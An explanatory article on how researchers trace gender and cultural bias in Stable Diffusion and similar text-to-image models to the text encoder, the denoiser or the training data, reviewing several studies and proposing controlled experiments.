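# Tracing bias in text-to-image models to the text encoder, the denoiser or the training data

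## How text-to-image systems are built, and what it means to locate a bias

A text-to-image system takes a written description, the prompt, and returns a matching picture. Most of the well-known ones since 2022 are diffusion models, neural networks that start from random noise and remove it in small steps until an image is left. A hundred requests for "a photo of a nurse" will typically produce mostly women, and a hundred for "a photo of a CEO" mostly men. Researchers call these prompts neutral because they don't name a gender, a race or an age, so the system must have supplied the skew. It could come from the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, from the denoiser, which turns noise into an image, or from the captioned pictures that developers trained either one on.

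In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues generated images of 146 professions with three systems and used a captioning model to describe them. Among captions with a gendered word, 38% mentioned a woman for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for OpenAI's DALL·E 2. The average share of women in the same professions was 47%, according to US labour statistics. Averages like these can hide bias in individual professions, since a surplus of female nurses and a surplus of male engineers cancel out. The figures also describe only the finished images, and the team wrote that "it is hard to disentangle which module is responsible for downstream behavior".

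### From the prompt to the picture

The example here is Stable Diffusion 1, which Stability AI and several partners released in August 2022, according to the news site The Decoder. It is old by now, but anyone can download its weights and examine them, and *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) described it as the field's preferred testbed.

A tokeniser first splits the prompt "a photo of a nurse" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and adds a marker at each end. The tokens then go into the text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion 1 is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks (one for text, one for images) that OpenAI published in 2021. The encoder returns one vector, a list of numbers, for every position in the prompt. The sequence of vectors is called the prompt embedding.

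*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) specifies that CLIP's text encoder passes information only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "photo" is therefore the same whether the prompt goes on to mention a nurse or a plumber, and anything specific to nurses has to be in the vector at "nurse" or in those after it. When CLIP scores a caption against a picture, it uses only the vector at the end marker, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the vectors at all positions, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group behind the architecture. So a finding that CLIP matches the caption "a nurse" to photographs of women concerns only one of the vectors the denoiser receives, and CLIP processes that vector further before scoring.

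The denoiser is a U-Net, a convolutional network with about 860 million parameters. It works on a latent, a grid of numbers much smaller than the picture, rather than on pixels. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses pictures into latents and can expand latents back into pictures. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, the latent is a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. Generation starts from a latent of pure random noise. At each step, the U-Net estimates the noise remaining in the latent, and the sampling program removes some of it. This step is repeated perhaps fifty times.

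The prompt enters through the U-Net's cross-attention layers, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, define as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's current description of each region of the image, $y$ is the prompt, $\tau(y)$ is its embedding, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each image region yields a query (a row of $Q$), and each token yields a key and a value. The softmax turns the match between a region's query and all the keys into weights that sum to one. The region receives the average of the token values, weighted by these numbers. A region where a face is forming may take much of its input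 from the value for "nurse".

The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ belong to the denoiser. If the vector for "nurse" leans measurably towards women, $W_V$ and the layers after it could magnify the lean's effect on the picture or remove it. They could also associate female features with a "nurse" vector that has no such lean, as long as it differs from the vectors for other words.

One more operation stands between the U-Net and the image. The U-Net makes two noise estimates at each step, one with the prompt embedding $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampling program combines them by a rule that comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*:

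$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing).$$

If we define the guidance scale as $s=1+w$, the same rule becomes $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)]$, the form used in *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025). At $s=1$ the rule returns the prompted estimate unchanged. Above 1 it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. The sample code on the CompVis card sets the scale to 7.5.

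Ho and Salimans designed guidance to trade variety for quality, and this trade can amplify a skew. In the ideal case, guidance samples images in proportion to $p(z\mid c)\,p(c\mid z)^{w}$, so it favours images that are distinctive of the prompt as well as compatible with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women make up 70% of nurses and 50% of people in general in a denoiser's distribution, and that women and men differ in no other way that matters to the model. Guidance then turns odds of $7:3$ into odds of $7^{s}:3^{s}$, where $s = 1 + w$ is the guidance scale. At a scale of 2 the odds are 49 to 9, or 84% women, and at 7.5 the share is over 99%. Real generators may not follow this arithmetic, and Ho and Salimans warn that a trained network's two estimates do not in general combine into the gradient of any classifier. The example still shows that a severe skew in the images does not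 require an equally severe one in the encoder, the denoiser or the training data.

After the last step, the autoencoder expands the latent into the final image. It never receives the prompt, so it cannot on its own make nurses female and plumbers male.

### What each part learned, and from which pictures

The denoiser's training consists of one exercise, repeated on a very large scale. The training program takes a picture and its caption, compresses the picture to a latent, mixes in a random amount of noise $\epsilon$, and has the U-Net estimate that noise from the spoiled latent, the noise level and the caption's embedding. It then adjusts the weights so as to reduce

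$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y)\big)\big\rVert_2^{2}\Big],$$

the average squared error of the estimate. In Stable Diffusion this updates the U-Net's weights, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ among them, and nothing else. The autoencoder has finished its own training by then. The text encoder stays as OpenAI left it ("fixed, pretrained", on the CompVis card). For about a tenth of the examples in the later 1.x versions the program also blanks the caption, which is how the same U-Net learns the estimate for an empty prompt that guidance needs.

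Gender appears nowhere in this loss. But squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average noise over all the training pictures that fit what it has received, and for a latent that is still almost pure noise, those are simply the pictures whose captions have that embedding. A denoiser that fitted its data perfectly, sampled without guidance, would give back nurses in the proportions of its own training set. (How far real denoisers fall short of this ideal decides whether an encoder can matter at all, beyond keeping different prompts apart.)

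CLIP has a history of its own, with another dataset. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, with at most 20,000 pairs for each. They trained both halves of CLIP from scratch on a matching task. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the vector of image $i$ and the vector of text $j$, times a learned scale. The loss is

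$$L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}}}\right],$$

which falls as each image moves closer to its own text and away from the $N-1$ others. If most web photographs with "nurse" in the caption show women, then a text vector for "nurse" that sits near pictures of women will tend to lower the loss. The loss contains no penalty for it.

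An association between nurses and women on the web can thus reach the picture by two routes. CLIP's text encoder may have learned it from OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs before Stable Diffusion was trained, or the denoiser may have learned it from LAION, a family of public datasets of images and captions. People describe the stereotype as "inherited from CLIP" in the first case and "learned from LAION" in the second. Both collections come from much the same internet, so the two routes would produce much the same pictures.

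Rombach and colleagues trained the 2021 prototype's text encoder together with its denoiser, using only LAION-400M, so a skew in its images could come from only one set of captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion's developers used a pretrained text encoder instead, so a skew could also come from the data that encoder was trained on.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* names a different encoder, from OpenCLIP, the open reimplementation of CLIP. That encoder was trained on LAION data, according to LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-H/14*. Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*, a page for a converted copy of version 2.1, lists the same encoder and the same family of datasets.

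| | Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder (fixed) | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
| Encoder's training data | OpenAI's 400 million web pairs | LAION-2B, English subset |
| Denoiser's training data | LAION-2B, English, and subsets of it | Subsets of LAION-5B, filtered for pornography and for aesthetic score |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 differ in more than their text encoder. Stability AI trained the 2.0 denoiser from scratch on pictures that had passed different filters, so the fall from 38% to 33% in the captions that Luccioni and colleagues counted could come from the encoder, the new selection of pictures, or both. Schuhmann (2022) reports that OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million LAION pairs match or come close to OpenAI's on tasks such as classification and retrieval, but two encoders can perform similarly on those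 tasks and still represent nurses differently. In version 2, the encoder and denoiser also learned from overlapping collections, so asking "CLIP or LAION?" now means asking whether a bias in one family of data reached the images through the encoder, the denoiser, or both.

### Biased compared with what?

"Bias" needs a reference point, and researchers use several. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) surveys and classifies how the field uses the term. Some researchers take an even split between groups as the target (demographic parity), while others take real-world shares such as labour statistics (proportional representation). A third comparison is with the training images, and a generator shows bias amplification if its output is more skewed than the images it was trained on.

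The verdict can change with the reference, and so can its direction. Here is an invented case in which a generator produces 100 nurses, 80 of them women:

| Reference point | Women in the reference | Gap in the output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | +30 points | Strong skew towards women |
| Training images with "nurse" in the caption | 70% | +10 points | Amplification |
| Nurses in the workforce | 88% | −8 points | Too few women |

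The first row leaves a gap of 30 points to explain, and the training images could account for 20 of them. In the second row, the training images cannot explain the gap by themselves, so the cause may involve the encoder, guidance, or a mismatch between the prompt and the captions. The third row shows no stereotype of nurses as women to trace, because the generated images have a smaller share of women than hospital wards do. A claim that a bias "comes from" a component is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which row it refers to.

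The training-data row is further complicated because Stable Diffusion 1 has two bodies of training data. Researchers can count nurses in LAION but not in OpenAI's 400 million pairs, which OpenAI never published. The LAION data also changed during training. Version 1.4 began on the whole English part of LAION-2B and finished on a subset selected by an automatic aesthetic score, and the share of women among nurses may differ between the two.

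Comparing a model's output with real-world shares requires choosing a country and year. Most studies choose the United States, and generators match it poorly. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the actual US workforce. Wu and colleagues, who note that the meaning of "gender bias" varies from paper to paper, compare images rather than count people. They call a model biased if its images for neutral prompts are consistently more similar to those for masculine prompts than to those for feminine ones, or the reverse, or if particular objects appear more often with one gender.

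All the counts depend on judgements about pictures of people who do not exist. As Luccioni and colleagues stress, a generated nurse has no gender, only features that viewers interpret as one. The measuring tools are themselves models with their own biases, and they may not assign a gender at all. When the same team had a second model describe each person's appearance in a word or short phrase, fewer than half of its answers contained a gendered word, and the percentages exclude the rest.

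### Three questions inside the word "source"

If a study has settled those questions and found a skew, calling CLIP the source could still mean any of three things. Evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that CLIP is a carrier, a component that the bias passes through on its way to the image. An experimenter can test this by changing the component's output in the finished system and checking whether the skew changes too. For a text encoder, a positive result is almost guaranteed, because the denoiser has no other access to the prompt and can treat nurses differently from plumbers only if their embeddings differ. Replacing the embedding of "a photo of a nurse" with that of "a photo of a male nurse" will produce images of men, wherever the original skew arose. Such an edit may be a good remedy, but it is weak evidence of the skew's origin. The same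 is true of edits to the cross-attention layers, since everything in the prompt also has to pass through them.

A stronger claim is that the component is enough to produce the bias. For the text encoder, this would mean that biased embeddings produce biased images even when the denoiser has learned from balanced images. Testing this requires a system in which everything except the encoder is balanced. Stable Diffusion as released doesn't qualify, because its denoiser learned from LAION, which isn't balanced. Even in a suitable system, the result may hold at one guidance scale but not at another.

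Most people who attribute a bias to a component mean that it originated there, and that the output would not have had the bias if the component or its dataset had been different in training. The direct test of this counterfactual is to build the system it describes. One would train a CLIP on data with as many male nurses as female, train a denoiser on top of it with LAION unchanged, and count the male and female nurses in the output. CompVis put the computing time for Stable Diffusion 1 at 150,000 hours on A100 processors, and Stability AI put version 2 at 200,000. Researchers therefore look for substitutes that need less computing, such as small models, partial retraining and comparisons of existing systems.

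Statements about where bias comes from often leave unclear which of these claims is meant. In their survey, Smith and colleagues describe the text encoder as the first entry point for bias and argue that, if it links "doctor" mainly with men, generation is restricted before it starts. The encoder plausibly carries this link, but the claim that the link restricts the image is a claim about sufficiency, and it holds only if the denoiser's own learned matrices pass the link on. They attribute amplification to the denoiser and add that the autoencoder may lose fine detail that is rare in its training data, such as particular skin tones. This is a sensible list of possible sources, but it is based on the system's design rather than on an experiment that changes one part at a time. The developers were no more specific in their notes for Stable Diffusion 1, available in a copy on GitLink, where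 they wrote that the model mirrors biases "present in its training data", which is consistent with either route.

The counterfactual test can also mislead when two components can each produce the bias on their own. Suppose both routes are at work, and either would be enough to make most of the generated nurses women. An experimenter who balances only CLIP's data, or only LAION, still gets mostly women and could wrongly conclude that the balanced dataset was not a source of the bias. The skew disappears only when both are balanced. So if the bias survives a change to one component, the experiment shows that the component was not necessary given the rest of the system. The same component might still produce the bias in a system where the rest was balanced.

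## Measuring gender associations in prompt embeddings across Stable Diffusion versions

Researchers can look for the bias inside the finished system instead of retraining it, which takes less compute. Wu and colleagues, who believed they were the first to do this, measured gender differences in the prompt embedding, in the latent that the U-Net produces at its last step, and in the image.

### Neutral, feminine and masculine prompts

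Each prompt triplet has a neutral, a feminine and a masculine version. The team took captions from four public collections, kept those that contained "person" or "people" and no other word for a human being, and swapped in "woman" or "women" for the feminine version and "man" or "men" for the masculine one. ChatGPT supplied a fifth set of sentences about people at work, and the team added "female" or "male" before the profession. The five sets hold nearly 73,000 triplets. The three images for each triplet start from the same random noise, so they differ only because of the change in wording.

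In prompt space the measure is an average cosine similarity,

$$s_P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf t_i,\mathbf t_i'),$$

where $\mathbf t_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th neutral prompt and $\mathbf t_i'$ that of its feminine (or masculine) counterpart. A value of 1 means that the two embeddings point the same way. The team applied the same formula to the final latents, in what they call denoising space. For the images they used six measures, some of pixel structure and some of features from image-recognition networks, of which DINO is one that has no connection with CLIP. These are the results for 418 triplets from one of the caption collections:

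| Similarity of the neutral version to | SD 1.4 | SD 2.0 | SD 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| feminine, prompt embedding | 0.909 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| masculine, prompt embedding | 0.931 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| feminine, final latent | 0.770 | 0.767 | 0.755 |
| masculine, final latent | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.782 |
| feminine, image (DINO) | 0.543 | 0.545 | 0.527 |
| masculine, image (DINO) | 0.576 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

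The neutral version is closer to the masculine one in every column and at every stage, and the other datasets give the same ordering. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), the journal version of the study, scores each object in the images from 0 (appears only with feminine prompts) to 1 (only with masculine ones). In Stable Diffusion 2.0, suits score between 0.96 and 0.98 and earrings 0.03 or less, although the prompts in a triplet differ only in the gender word. Overall, the objects in neutral images also match those in masculine images better than those in feminine ones.

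The journal version concludes that "gender bias originates from text embedding" and persists through the rest of the process. It argues that the bias is already present at the earliest stage in all three models, even though version 1.4 has a different text encoder from the other two.

The earliest stage at which a lean shows up need not be where the later ones come from. If the encoder and the denoiser had each learned a default towards men from their own data, the table would look just as it does. It also has only two independent stages, since the final latent is the U-Net's finished output and the image is the same thing after decoding. (Elsewhere in both versions the team makes a milder suggestion, that the disparities come from an interplay between the embeddings and the way cross-attention ties parts of the image to words.)

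### Version 1.4 against 2.x as an accidental encoder swap

The encoder changed between versions 1.4 and 2.0, so the same table allows a rough test of the conclusion. The neutral embedding is closer to the masculine one than to the feminine one by 0.022 in version 1.4, but by only 0.002 in 2.0 and 2.1. If this gap were causing the one in the images, the gaps at later stages should have shrunk too. In the final latents, the gap went from 0.028 in 1.4 to 0.023 in 2.0 and 0.027 in 2.1. In DINO's comparison of the images, it rose slightly, from 0.033 to 0.036 and then 0.039.

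Raw cosine similarities from two encoders are not directly comparable, though, because OpenCLIP places the neutral, feminine and masculine versions of a prompt so close together that any gap must be small. A fairer comparison subtracts each similarity from 1 to get a distance, then takes the ratio of the two distances. In version 1.4, the feminine embedding is 32% farther from the neutral one than the masculine embedding is. In 2.x it is about 11% farther, though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 5% to 17%. The same calculation for the final latents gives 14%, 11% and 12% for the three Stable Diffusion versions. The neutral prompt's lean toward the masculine one therefore fell by roughly two thirds in the embeddings but changed little in the denoiser's output.

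Versions 2.0 and 2.1 share an encoder, and their prompt similarities agree to the third decimal, so any difference between their images must have arisen after the encoder. The latent gap differs by 0.004 between these versions, and the DINO gap by 0.003. The same two gaps changed by similar amounts, 0.005 and 0.003, between versions 1.4 and 2.0, which differ in their encoder and in many other ways.

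This fits poorly with the claim that the bias originates in the text embedding, but does not refute it, because the text encoder was not the only component that changed. The journal article describes the three versions as sharing a structure and differing in their text encoders, but Stability AI had also trained a new denoiser on differently filtered images. The new denoiser could have amplified a weaker gender association in the embedding more strongly, or the new training images could have added as much bias as the new encoder removed. The table does not rule out either possibility.

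The table can't support the inference that the journal version draws from the change of encoder. If images generated with two different encoders show the same gender bias, both encoders may have learned it from similar web data, or the encoder may make no difference.

### Occupations in CLIP's text space

An average over thousands of captions about "a person" measures a general default towards men, but it is a poor measure of stereotypes about particular occupations, such as nursing. To study those, researchers use embedding probes, which measure the vectors of chosen words without generating images.

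Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, used a simple one. They call an embedding biased when the prompt for an occupation lies closer to one gendered version of itself than to another, and they measured this in CLIP for twelve occupations:

| Occupation | Similarity to "male …" | Similarity to "female …" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 | 0.052 |
| chemist | 0.962 | 0.923 | 0.039 |
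| chef | 0.954 | 0.918 | 0.036 |
| architect | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.033 |
| biologist | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.029 |
| professor | 0.968 | 0.950 | 0.018 |
| doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| teacher | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| librarian | 0.962 | 0.951 | 0.011 |
| hairdresser | 0.951 | 0.958 | −0.007 |
| receptionist | 0.954 | 0.962 | −0.008 |
| nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 | −0.022 |

The order of the occupations looks much like the stereotype, but the zero point does not. Nine of the twelve lean male, including teacher and librarian, and the average difference is about 0.018 towards men. The word "male" may move a CLIP vector less than "female" does, whatever noun follows it. Subtracting the average would put teacher and librarian slightly on the female side, but it would move doctor there too. A better correction would need a set of control nouns with no stereotype attached, such as "pedestrian" or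 "passenger".

Other probes of CLIP give different results from this one for particular words. *FAIRT2V* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of text-to-video generators, scored sixteen occupations. For each, it averaged CLIP's embeddings of sentences such as "a teacher is writing a report" to get a neutral vector $\mathbf n$, and did the same with "male" and "female" added to get $\mathbf m$ and $\mathbf f$. The difference $\langle \mathbf n,\mathbf m\rangle-\langle \mathbf n,\mathbf f\rangle$ is a local index, similar to the last column above. The study then combined the differences between $\mathbf m$ and $\mathbf f$ from all sixteen occupations into one gender axis, giving more weight to occupations with a larger index. An occupation's final score is the projection of its neutral vector onto this axis, and by this score teachers lean female.

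The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different sentences and measures. But the direction of CLIP's gender association for "teacher" depends on the probe, so anyone claiming that this association causes a skew in pictures of teachers has to choose a probe first.

### An audit that blames the diffusion stage

Probes have also led to the opposite conclusion from that of Wu and colleagues. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, audited DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 stage by stage, with CLIP as the measuring instrument throughout. Their basic quantity is an association score, the average cosine similarity between a target and a set of male examples minus the average for a set of female ones. A positive score means a male lean. They calculated it in four combinations:

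- $TT$ compares the target word with gendered words such as "father" and "sister".
- $II$ compares generated images of the target with generated images of men and women.
- $ITP$ and $IT$ mix the two, setting words against images.

Two further quantities compare the stages,

$$\delta=\big|\,|II|-|TT|\,\big|,\qquad \alpha=\left|\frac{ITP+IT}{2\,TT}\right|.$$

They call $\delta$, the part that the steps after CLIP contribute, "diffusion bias" and $\alpha$ "bias amplification". In Stable Diffusion 2, the amplification is 1.71 for "engineer", 7.04 for "nurse" and 26.02 for "gymnastics". They conclude that the diffusion process itself adds to the bias.

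Because $\alpha$ has the text score in its denominator, it becomes enormous whenever CLIP's words are nearly neutral. How near "nurse" comes to neutral follows from the published numbers. For Stable Diffusion 2 the four scores add up to −0.10, and $\delta$ is 0.06. Let $x$ be the size of the text score, and assume that the scores involving images all lean female. Then

$$0.10\approx(x+0.06)+2(7.04)\,x\pm x,$$

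which gives an $x$ of about 0.003 whichever sign the last term has. The figures for DALL·E 2 lead to nearly the same value, as they should, because the text score doesn't depend on the generator. So the word at the female end of the table from Kuchlous and colleagues is close to neutral in this audit. For "engineer" the same arithmetic gives roughly 0.01 towards men. A general male offset in CLIP's text vectors could explain both: it would cancel part of the female lean of "nurse" and add to the male lean of "engineer". It would also explain why the large amplification values nearly all belong to targets with a female stereotype.

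Near-neutral words followed by skewed pictures don't establish that the bias arises after the encoder. Cosines between two texts and cosines between two images have different typical sizes in CLIP, so a difference between $|II|$ and $|TT|$ doesn't necessarily mean that anything after the encoder added bias. Mandal and colleagues also assume that both systems use CLIP for their prompts, but version 2 uses OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, which is not among the encoders they averaged over. Their text score for Stable Diffusion 2 therefore doesn't measure the encoder that the system uses. This error weakens one of their reasons for suspecting the architecture, which is that the two systems show different amounts of bias despite supposedly sharing an encoder.

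### Predicting the pictures from the embeddings

A probe is more trustworthy if it predicts what the model generates. Kuchlous and colleagues tested this for Stable Diffusion 2.1, using portraits of 146 professions published by Luccioni and colleagues. For each profession, they divided the similarity between "profession, man" and the bare profession by the similarity between "profession, woman" and the bare profession. A ratio above 1 means the embedding leans male. They plotted this ratio against the share of portraits that showed men, fitted a straight line, and described the result as "a mild correlation".

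The "mild" correlation may understate or overstate the true relation. Noise in the ratios and shares would lower the measured correlation even if the underlying relation were strong. But another CLIP model classified the portraits as men or women. If CLIP tends to misclassify people in scrubs as women, that error raises the female share of the professions whose words CLIP associates with women, and the correlation comes out too high. Labels from people, or from a classifier unrelated to CLIP, would remove this source of error.

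Wang and Specia (2024), in *MoESD*, report a closer match. They took the eight most male-biased and eight most female-biased occupations from an earlier count of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images and embedded "The photo of the face of a …" for each, using the text encoders of versions 1.5 (CLIP) and 2.1 (OpenCLIP). They then plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which maps long vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. A clear boundary separates the two groups of occupations with both encoders, and they conclude that the text encoder already contains the bias.

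A boundary between two groups of jobs may reflect something other than gender. If one list consists mostly of manual trades and the other of office and care work, an encoder that encoded nothing about gender would still place "roofer" near "plumber" and far from "receptionist". The comparison also uses just sixteen occupations, chosen for their extreme results.

Their second test also covers cases between the extremes. They compute a projection that shrinks the difference between pairs such as "male nurse" and "female nurse", then apply it to the neutral embedding. They count the occupation as male-skewed if this changes the neutral prompt's similarity to the male version more than its similarity to the female one. The result matches the majority gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images for 79% of occupations (a version for skin tone reaches 68%). Such scores should be compared with a base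 rate. If men were the majority in the images for 70% of the occupations, for example, always answering "male" would be right 70% of the time.

Wang and Specia also used the image counts to choose the projection's strength $\lambda$, so the 79% partly measures fit. The best value was 4000 for version 1.5 and 100 for 2.1, which they attribute to different gender biases in the two encoders. The difference could also come from the overall scale of the vectors. In their formula, $\lambda$ multiplies the squared differences between male and female embeddings, so rescaling the vectors changes the best $\lambda$ even if the bias stays the same. Moreover, the labels for both versions came from images generated by version 1.5.

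In the latest and strongest claim from these studies, Zhong and colleagues conclude that the text pathway is "the primary source of demographic bias" in text-to-video models, although their list of contributions more cautiously calls it "a primary source". They base this on videos generated with Open-Sora, an openly available text-to-video model, using neutral prompts for four of their sixteen occupations, with 100 videos for each. CEOs and doctors, whose embeddings lean male, appeared mostly as men, while nurses and teachers appeared mostly as women. When the prompt named a gender, the videos matched it.

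Four occupations are very few for such a large claim, and these four carry such familiar stereotypes that almost any part of the system exposed to web data would reproduce them. The team also notes that text-to-video models take their embeddings from CLIP, from a text-only model called T5, or from both, but the leaning scores cover only CLIP.

### Why prediction does not settle the origin

More occupations and better labels would not show whether the embeddings cause the skew in the pictures, because even a perfect correlation between the two would have several explanations. CLIP and the denoiser both learned from web pictures, so the gender lean of a profession's embedding and the skew of its images would correlate even if the lean had no effect on the denoiser. Kuchlous and colleagues write that either the embedding or the imbalance in LAION could have caused their own result, so they went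 on to train a small generator on balanced images.

A probe can also measure differences between embeddings that the denoiser doesn't use. Cosine similarity treats all directions in the embedding alike, while the denoiser multiplies the embedding by the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which can remove some directions. In a made-up two-dimensional example, the neutral prompt is at $(0,0)$, the feminine one at $(3,1)$ and the masculine one at $(1,2)$. The neutral prompt is nearer to the masculine prompt, at a distance of 2.2, than to the feminine one, at 3.2. If the first coordinate records how unusual the phrase is and $W_V$ discards it, the distances become 2 to the masculine prompt and 1 to the feminine one, so the neutral prompt is nearer to the feminine one in what the denoiser receives.

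Kuchlous and colleagues' probe also uses only one vector per prompt, the kind that CLIP compares with images, whereas Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives the whole sequence of vectors.

The videos with explicit gender cues don't show where the bias comes from. They show only that Open-Sora follows the words "male" and "female" in a prompt, as any usable generator must. The remedy that Zhong and colleagues propose doesn't locate the source either. It moves the neutral prompt's embedding along the arc that runs through the embeddings of the male and female versions, and they report that this reduces the bias substantially. But it gives the denoiser a deliberate mixture of two gendered prompts, which could balance the output wherever the imbalance came from.

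A probe alone shows only that the encoder's vectors contain an association that a denoiser could use. A regression could provide somewhat stronger evidence without training a new image model. It would predict the share of women in each profession's generated images from the gender association in its embedding and the share of women in its training images. If the embedding still improved the prediction after controlling for the training images, the common-cause explanation would be less likely. It would remain possible, because counts of training images also contain errors, and the embedding could reflect whatever the counts missed.

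### A clean encoder swap

Comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.x can't isolate the text encoder's effect because too much else changed between them. A controlled comparison would train the same denoiser design on the same images and captions for the same number of steps, varying only the frozen text encoder. Each denoiser would have to learn its own $W_K$ and $W_V$, because matrices fitted to one encoder's coordinates don't work with another's. These learned differences count as part of the encoder's effect, because the question is what the finished system would have drawn if its developers had started from a different encoder.

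Comparing OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 would show whether the choice between those two encoders matters, but they differ in size as well as training data, and the larger one may separate prompts better. To isolate the encoder's bias, one would train two encoders of the same size, one on ordinary image-text pairs and the other on the same pairs after balancing men and women within each occupation.

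One training run per encoder is not enough either, because two runs that differ only in their random starting weights may produce different shares of women. Suppose the standard deviation between runs with the same encoder is 4 percentage points. With three runs for each encoder, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $4\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 3.3 points, so a true effect of 5 points could easily be missed. Ten runs each would reduce the error to 1.8 points. Each occupation also needs several hundred images, because if 70% of the nurses are women, a sample of 100 has a standard error of 4.6 points. It would also help to use the same starting noise for both systems and human labels instead of CLIP's. The count should include images generated at a guidance scale of 1 as well as the usual 7.5.

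Even this design would miss the encoder's effect if the training pictures alone could produce the skew. The remedy is to train models with all four combinations of encoder (ordinary or balanced) and pictures (ordinary or balanced), several times each.

None of the studies above varied the encoder alone. An experiment that does so could start with a small denoiser and a few dozen occupations. Kuchlous and colleagues suggest continuing the investigation with open models whose training images are public, such as CommonCanvas, a diffusion model trained on Creative Commons images. Experimenters can then count the images of nurses, for example, before training starts.

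## Retraining only the text encoder while the denoiser stays fixed

Keeping a trained denoiser and retraining only the text encoder takes far less computing than training a new denoiser for every encoder. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) retrained only the encoder to study a bias that a single letter can trigger.

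### Lookalike letters

Unicode, the standard computers use to store text, treats the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic A as three different characters, even though they look the same. Struppek and colleagues replaced one Latin letter in a prompt with a lookalike from another script, usually in a word that carries little meaning. DALL·E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture when "A city in bright sunshine" began with a Greek A, and two of the pictures looked like Athens with Mount Lycabettus in view. When they replaced the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress", nearly all the pictures showed stereotypes of the culture associated with that script, including its clothes and jewellery.

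Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed much the same effect, though sometimes less clearly. To measure it, the team took thirty prompts such as "A small town", inserted a lookalike letter, and generated ten images with it and ten without, from the same starting noise. An OpenCLIP model then scored how well each image matched a prompt that names the culture, such as "A small Greek town". The team calls the average percentage rise in this score "Relative Bias". The Greek letter mostly changed the buildings in the images, while the Korean and African letters strongly affected the people shown.

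They also tested whether the encoder links letters to cultures before any image exists. Let $A$ be a set of Latin letters and $B$ a set of letters from another script. The score of a word $w$ is

$$s_w=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b),$$

where the cosines compare text embeddings. The test compares seven Western words $X$, such as "USA" and "Berlin", with seven words $Y$ for the other culture, such as "Greece" and "Athens". Its effect size is

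$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the average scores of the two groups of words and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores of all fourteen.

| Script | CLIP, $d$ | CLIP, $p$ | Multilingual CLIP, $d$ | Multilingual CLIP, $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | 0.0003 | −0.46 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | 0.0003 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
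| Korean | 1.61 | 0.0006 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.0210 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

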